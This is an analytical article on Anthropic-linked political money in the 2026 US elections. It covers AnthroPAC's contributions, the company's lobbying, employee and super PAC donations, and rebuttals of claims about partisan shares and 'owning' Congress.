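The recipients' positions partly overlap with Anthropic's. Several recipients led bills that the company supports or that resemble its proposals, while others opposed it on state laws or worked mainly on different questions. Most of the 81 recipients have no AI record distinctive enough to classify, and it would be misleading to count them as allies because they voted with nearly everyone else.

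### What Anthropic lobbied on

Lobbying reports list the subjects a company raised with the government, so they offer a second way to understand why certain committees mattered. Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of the year, just before it created the PAC. Spending rose to nearly $2 million in the second quarter. The six-month total was more than $3.5 million, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

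The table matches subjects in the first-quarter report with the committees that usually handle them.

| Subject | Main committees | Leaders who received money | Leaders who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense procurement, supply chain risk and rules for military use of AI | Armed Services | Reed, Rogers, Smith | Wicker |
| Chip export controls | House Foreign Affairs, Senate Banking | Mast, Meeks | Tim Scott, Warren |
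| AI legislation and standards, children's online safety | House Energy and Commerce, House Science, Senate Commerce | Guthrie, Pallone, Lofgren, Cantwell | Cruz, Babin |
| Energy infrastructure and permitting | House Energy and Commerce, Senate Energy | Guthrie, Pallone, Heinrich | Mike Lee |
| Budgets for agencies and for the Energy Department's AI program | Appropriations | Murray | Collins, Cole, DeLauro |

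The recipients match the subjects Anthropic lobbied on well in the House and unevenly in the Senate. But Anthropic lobbied on so many subjects, including health care, the workforce and users' well-being, that almost any list of senior lawmakers would match some of them. The lobbying report lists the House, the Senate and the White House as the bodies contacted but doesn't identify individual members, so it can't show whether AnthroPAC gave to the people Anthropic's lobbyists met.

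Lobbyists must list certain earlier government jobs, and the report shows that two of the lobbyists worked for lawmakers on AnthroPAC's list. Benjamin Merkel worked for Senator Murray for more than a decade, finally as legislative director. Justin Maturo was deputy chief of staff to a "RepTran" from January 2025, which must be Derek Tran, who entered the House that month. Tran, a first-term member, is otherwise not an obvious choice, although his seat on Armed Services and his competitive district are possible explanations. Existing relationships could account for some contributions that neither committee power nor AI policy explains well.

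### Company interests and AI policy

One could read all this as evidence that AnthroPAC served Anthropic's business and used AI safety as a respectable label. The company had urgent problems in Washington, where the Pentagon had canceled its contract and labeled it a supply chain risk. Its lobbyists were working on defense procurement, the supply chain designation and the rules for military use of AI. When the PAC launched, Bloomberg Government noted that many large corporations use PACs to support candidates who suit their business interests.

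The contributions to members of the armed services committees fit this reading, since any company with a grievance against the Pentagon would want to know the committees' leaders. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) went to those leaders, Wicker, Rogers, Reed and Smith, in October. AnthroPAC supported all of them except Wicker.

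A second dispute began in June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models and effectively forced them offline. A news story reposted by the office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, said the government had given no official explanation. Liccardo later received money from AnthroPAC, though he sits on none of the committees counted. Anthropic created the PAC two months before the controls, so they can't be the reason it exists, but they could have influenced its choice of recipients, since its first dated payment was on June 29.

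Warner's response to that dispute shows that a politician can be useful to Anthropic without taking its side. According to *White House’s Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026), a reposted news story, Warner asked, "why are we allowing these entities to put this out without testing?" The question was aimed at AI developers, including Anthropic, but it is also consistent with the company's own call for mandatory testing.

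The main argument against reading the contributions as business-driven is that military use of AI and chip export controls are also AI policy. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may require Congress to decide what limits an AI company can place on military use of its models. Chip controls affect which countries can build the most capable systems. Anthropic argues in an essay about 2028 that access to chips is the most important ingredient in AI development and that export controls have held China back. It argued for such controls before it had a PAC.

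Anthropic benefits commercially from those controls because they limit Chinese competitors. The argument may still be sincere, but support for a chip bill isn't enough to tell whether the company's motive was security or profit. The same is true of rules that apply only to the largest developers, which would impose costs on Anthropic but also on its main rivals.

The evidence is somewhat stronger against a narrower business motive, that AnthroPAC mainly wanted government money. The appropriations committees would have been a natural target for that, but in both chambers they have slightly fewer recipients than chance would predict, and three of their four leaders received nothing. AnthroPAC concentrated on House Energy and Commerce and supported Obernolte, Lieu, Heinrich and Schumer, which suggests an interest in AI legislation.

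It is harder to show that AnthroPAC chose recipients because they agreed with Anthropic. Guthrie received money after overseeing the moratorium, while Trahan and Hawley led safety bills and received none. It seems more likely that AnthroPAC gave money to be heard by the people who will write AI laws, including some who may write laws Anthropic dislikes.

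## How the PAC's giving compares with other Anthropic-linked money

AnthroPAC gave about half of its money to Republicans. When Anthropic registered the PAC in April 2026, a few Trump allies predicted that it would favor Democrats, but that prediction fits the employees' own gifts much better. Transformer tracks their donations to seven candidates, all Democrats, which totaled $780,162 by mid-October, almost four times what AnthroPAC gave to its 81 candidates.

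AnthroPAC was also the smallest of the main channels for Anthropic-linked political money in this election cycle.

| Source | Recipients | Amount | Who chose the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public First Action, a nonprofit | $40 million | The company |
| Employees, including the chief executive | Four super PACs | $4.15 million | Each donor |
| Employees | Seven candidates | $780,162 | Each donor |
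| AnthroPAC | 81 candidates and 20 committees | About $321,700 | The PAC |

### Where the 99.8 percent figure comes from

One statistic seems to support the Trump allies. It puts the Democratic share of Anthropic-linked donations at 99.8 percent, or about $200 million in one version. Moynihan (2026) repeated the percentage in November in a New York Post opinion column, *Anthropic’s historic IPO will flood billions to Dems*, and credited the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group.

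The Bull Moose Project has used the same percentage for the share that two different groups of donors gave to Democrats. In *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, its president, Buzzetti, applied it to Anthropic's founders, board members and employees. Its report *The $43 Billion Machine* applies it to $611 million from a much wider group, which includes Anthropic's investors and wealthy backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it will do the most good. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, gave $135 million of that total. The two groups are unlikely to have given exactly the same share to Democrats, so at least one of the statements is probably wrong.

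The $200 million total resembles the one in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* (2025), which added up gifts from the company's chief executive, board members and investors. Chief executive Dario Amodei had given a little over $214,000, or about 0.1 percent of the $174 million. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings had given more than $20 million, all before he joined Anthropic's board in May 2025. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX and an early investor in Anthropic, gave $5.6 million to Joe Biden's 2020 campaign, before Anthropic was founded in 2021.

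These totals therefore mostly reflect the politics of a few very rich people, some of whom gave the money before they had any connection to the company. Readers can learn little from them about the company's staff and nothing about AnthroPAC.

The 99.8 percent figure doesn't hold in the 2026 elections for founders, board members and employees alone, though it may once have been roughly right for them because Hastings's gifts were so large. Co-founder Tom Brown gave $250,000 to a Republican super PAC, and two employees gave a total of $105,000 to Defending Our Values, a super PAC that supports Republicans. For that $355,000 to be only 0.2 percent of the group's donations, the group would have had to give about $177 million this cycle, but Transformer lists $5.29 million from employees.

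In 2026, employees gave roughly $1.67 million to recipients that clearly favor Democrats and $355,000 to recipients that clearly favor Republicans. The Democratic side received about 82 percent of this total, but its true share could be higher because Transformer's page omits many candidates.

### Tom Brown's Republican gifts

Brown gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, which works to elect Republican senators. That was more than AnthroPAC gave to all Republican candidates and committees combined.

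*Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026) also uses state databases, because federal records don't include gifts to state candidates. Brown gave $5,300 to Senator Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. He also appears to have given $25,000 to Project Red TX, which recruits Republicans for local races in Texas. Shultz is less sure that the second gift was Brown's because the donor's listed occupation is "engineer", though the name, employer and San Francisco zip code match his.

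Brown's earlier donations were small and all went to Democrats. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, found a $35 donation to Bernie Sanders in 2016 and later donations of $250 and $2,900 to Democrats running for the House. Brown's wife, Michelle Valentine, began giving to Republicans in April 2026, when Anthropic was in court against the Pentagon. Shultz considers the change a conveniently timed rebrand by Brown and notes that it coincided with Anthropic's efforts to win over the Trump administration.

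That is a plausible reading, though a donor can also change his mind. Either way, the money counts against the 99.8 percent claim.

Besides Brown, several Anthropic executives and employees gave to Blackburn in the same week of late June, which Shultz thinks points to a fundraiser or some other coordination. Blackburn had worked with Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, to remove the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws from a spending bill, so some of these donors may have been supporting her position on AI more than her party.

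### The candidates employees chose

Most of the employees' direct gifts on Transformer's page went to three Democratic state legislators running for the House.

| Candidate | From Anthropic employees | AI record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (New York) | $263,000 | Main author of the RAISE Act, which sets safety and reporting rules for leading AI developers | Lost the June primary |
| Scott Wiener (California) | $202,199 | Led the effort to pass SB 53, the state's AI safety law | Won |
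| Manny Rutinel (Colorado) | $191,863 | A sponsor of Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems | Won |

Bores and Wiener each received more from Anthropic employees than AnthroPAC gave to all its candidates combined. Transformer reported in May that their two laws had become models for several other states. Rutinel's law instead addresses the use of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending.

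Bores lost to Micah Lasher, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026) reports that Wiener defeated Connie Chan and will take over Pelosi's San Francisco seat. Rutinel unseated Gabe Evans, a first-term Republican, according to the Associated Press' *Democrat Manny Rutinel wins election to U.S. House* (2026).

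AnthroPAC gave nothing to any of the three. Timing may explain why it didn't give to Bores, because his primary was over before AnthroPAC's first dated payment on June 29. Wiener and Rutinel were still running in November. But supporting Rutinel would have meant opposing Evans, a sitting member of Congress, which a PAC that gives mainly to incumbents has good reason to avoid. AnthroPAC didn't give to Evans either.

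The other four candidates on Transformer's page are Mallory McMorrow and Abdul El-Sayed, who competed for the Democratic Senate nomination in Michigan; Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina; and Colin Allred of Texas. AnthroPAC gave to none of them, so its list doesn't overlap with the employees' seven candidates.

The real overlap may be larger, because the tracker isn't a full record of employees' giving. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, it covers a selected set of PACs with known ties to the AI industry. Transformer's broader analysis in May found that Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000 by the end of March. That total already exceeds what the seven candidates had received by October, and Bores and Wiener accounted for only about a third of it.

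The top employee donor in that analysis had given more than $146,000 across several campaigns. The legal maximum for all seven tracked candidates together is $49,000, so this person must have supported many others. *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) reports that employees also gave over $64,000 to state campaigns in Massachusetts. It would be wrong to conclude from the tracker that employees gave only to Democrats.

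### One donor's money, by two routes

Jan Leike, who led Anthropic's Alignment Science team until May 2026, gave through nearly every available channel:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| AnthroPAC | $5,000 |
| Bores, Wiener, Rutinel, McMorrow and El-Sayed | $7,000 each |
| Public First, a super PAC supporting candidates of both parties | $400,000 |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats | $100,000 |
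| Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans | $100,000 |

AnthroPAC received $5,000 of Leike's $640,000, less than 1 percent. His $35,000 in direct gifts went to five Democrats, none of whom held a seat in Congress. He had no right to choose how AnthroPAC spent his $5,000. If the PAC spent every donor's money in the same proportions, about half of what it spent from his gift went to Republicans, and almost all of it went to incumbents or groups connected to them.

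Of the 51 people who gave AnthroPAC the $5,000 maximum, at least 26 also gave to Bores, Wiener or Rutinel, and at least 14 gave to all three. Because the two groups of donors overlap, the difference between the PAC's recipients and the employees' candidates depends largely on who picked the recipients.

These donors may have seen no conflict, since an employee can want Wiener in Congress and also want the Republicans who run a committee to listen to the company.

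Anthropic told Transformer that its employees donate as private citizens. Donations by OpenAI employees make this easier to believe. Sixteen of them gave Bores a total of $86,000, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, while the company's president, Greg Brockman, was financing the super PAC network that opposed Bores. Zhao Li, a New York University professor who studies corporate political activity, told Mission Local that such workers have strong opinions and skills that are hard to replace, so they are freer to disagree with their employer.

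The same test isn't possible at Anthropic, because Amodei and the staff mostly supported the same side. Their agreement could come from shared beliefs, which is likely at a company that attracts people worried about AI, or partly from a wish to fit in.

### Public First Action and its super PACs

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Together, the two donations are about 124 times what AnthroPAC had spent by mid-October. AnthroPAC gives to politicians' committees, while Anthropic says its $40 million is for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate".

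Anthropic didn't disclose that restriction at first, and news outlets widely assumed that the February donation would pay for campaign ads. The company corrected them only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors.

The restriction still allows ads that can help a politician. Public First Action ran ads saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking voters to call him about AI safeguards. Such ads may not count as election activity under tax rules because they don't directly tell anyone how to vote.

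Anthropic's money could also help the group's election work indirectly, without anyone breaking the restriction. Just under half of the group's spending can go to elections, so each dollar it spends on education allows it to spend up to about a dollar of other donors' money on campaigns.

The nonprofit's three affiliated super PACs are Public First, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and Defending Our Values. Citation Needed's *Public First* shows they raised $12.9 million and spent $23.3 million on 14 races. Reported spending exceeds reported fundraising probably because super PACs must report election ads within a day or two but name their donors much later.

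Anthropic employees gave $3.15 million of the $12.9 million, including $1 million from Amodei on May 4 and $999,900 from Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff. Amodei's gift was more than twice what AnthroPAC had raised from all its donors by mid-October, and 200 times the most he could have given AnthroPAC in a year.

Most of the rest, about $8.5 million, appears to have come from Public First Action. If Anthropic's restriction was followed, that money must have come from donors other than Anthropic. This is plausible, since the group's leader, Brad Carson, said early in the year that it had raised nearly $50 million, when Anthropic had given only $20 million. But Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't check.

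The super PACs spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats and $6.5 million supporting Republicans, a much more Democratic split than AnthroPAC's. But $13.2 million of the Democratic money went to help Bores in a Democratic primary for a safe seat, where it had almost no chance of changing which party held the seat. In all other races, the super PACs spent about $2.4 million for Democrats, well under half of what they spent for Republicans.

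### Politicians helped by both

Citation Needed lists the eight candidates on whom the super PACs spent the most, supporting seven and opposing one. Only one of the eight, Representative Kevin Hern of Oklahoma, also received money from AnthroPAC. At least two other politicians appear both on AnthroPAC's list and in ads by Public First Action, the nonprofit.

| Politician | From AnthroPAC | Help from the Public First groups |
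|---|---|---|
| Rep. Kevin Hern (R-OK) | $1,000 | $808,300 in spending by Defending Our Values on his Senate campaign |
| Sen. Tom Cotton (R-AR) | $2,500 | Ads by Public First Action, according to Axios |
| Sen. Ashley Moody (R-FL) | $2,000 | Ads by Public First Action, according to Axios |
| Sen. Pete Ricketts (R-NE) | $2,000 | Ads by Public First Action, according to press reports in February |

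There is less evidence for Ricketts than for the others. None of the three senators' races is among the super PACs' eight biggest. The remaining six candidates shared about $2.6 million, so there could be more overlap among them.

All four are Republicans. This fits the strategy of a group that wants AI safeguards to be a bipartisan cause, and is the opposite of what the Trump allies predicted in April. But the overlap is much smaller than one would expect if AnthroPAC and the Public First groups were working from one list. The super PACs also supported two other sitting members of Congress, Foushee and Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. AnthroPAC gave to neither of them, and it did not give to Gottheimer.

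AnthroPAC gave Hern, who sat on none of the committees that handle AI, $1,000, its smallest contribution to any candidate. Defending Our Values spent 808 times as much. AnthroPAC's filings alone would suggest that people and groups linked to Anthropic had little interest in him.

### The claim that Anthropic "owns" a third of Congress

AnthroPAC's FEC filings don't support the claim, made in social media posts in November 2026, that Anthropic "owns" a third of Congress. The payments listed in those filings are the best primary source for such a count.

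Congress has 535 voting members, so a third is about 178. AnthroPAC gave to 81 candidates, equal to 15 percent of that membership. Adding Shelley Moore Capito, Vince Fong and Laurel Lee, whom it seems to have supported through other committees, brings the count to 84. AnthroPAC had $82,268 left in mid-October. Even if it had spent all of it on $1,000 checks to members it hadn't supported before, the count would have been 166.

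The Senate alone comes closer to a third, with 29 recipients out of 100 members. Someone may have applied that share to all of Congress, though this is a guess. A count could also reach a third by including every member who received a personal gift from an Anthropic employee, or help from a party committee that AnthroPAC supported. But the company didn't choose who received those gifts.

The word "owns" is a bigger problem than the count because it treats any contribution, however small, as a financial tie. Nine of the 81 candidates received $1,000 each, about a tenth of 1 percent of what the typical House member took from PACs and similar committees between 2021 and 2026. Losing that amount would probably barely affect a campaign.

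By the same standard, most members would have several owners. Meta's PAC gave to 33 of AnthroPAC's recipients. Meta and Anthropic can't both own those 33, especially when the two companies want different things from Congress. AnthroPAC gave to Brett Guthrie despite his role in the moratorium that Anthropic opposed.

A $1,000 check shows that someone at the PAC considered the recipient worth a contribution. It may also help a lobbyist get a meeting with a senior aide. That access is an advantage over people who can't write such checks, but it falls far short of control over the recipient.

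### The case against the combined money

Anthropic's $40 million, its employees' $5.29 million and the company's $3.5 million in lobbying during the first half of 2026 total about $49 million. AnthroPAC's spending is less than 1 percent of that. Critics therefore have a better argument if they don't treat the PAC as the main source of influence. A politician who receives a check from AnthroPAC may also know that people at the same company can finance ads worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

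Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) makes this argument about the whole industry. It counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors have given to super PACs and nonprofits that don't disclose their donors. It compares their approach to the cryptocurrency industry's heavy spending on elections and lobbying to resist regulation. On this view, the danger is that a few donors with a large financial interest in the rules help decide who can run a viable campaign and what officeholders do afterward. The argument applies even to donors who sincerely believe in their policies.

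Bull Moose Project expects the sums to grow. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which Moynihan values at potentially more than $100 billion once the company goes public. She predicts a windfall for Democrats, but the pledge is to philanthropic causes, and charities cannot legally support candidates. They can fund research and advocacy, so the money could still affect AI policy.

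Anthropic's defenders can reply that the combined total mixes money that different people control and spend for different purposes. The largest part may not go to elections, and employees backed candidates to whom AnthroPAC gave nothing. The company supports rules that would apply to itself, whereas the cryptocurrency industry mostly spent to avoid them. Supporters of lighter regulation also had more money. Leading the Future claimed by April to have raised $125 million, so their case might have dominated the campaign if Anthropic and its staff had stayed out.

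These replies work well against the charge that Anthropic runs a single coordinated operation, but less well against Campaign Legal Center's argument, which doesn't depend on coordination. A rule that binds Anthropic can still benefit it if smaller or less prepared rivals find the rule harder to meet. And money can influence politicians who only expect it to be spent. Transformer made this point about Anthropic's $20 million donation in February. For roughly two months, people in politics believed the money was financing campaign ads, although Anthropic had barred its use in elections, and that belief made the Public First groups look like a credible match for Leading the Future.
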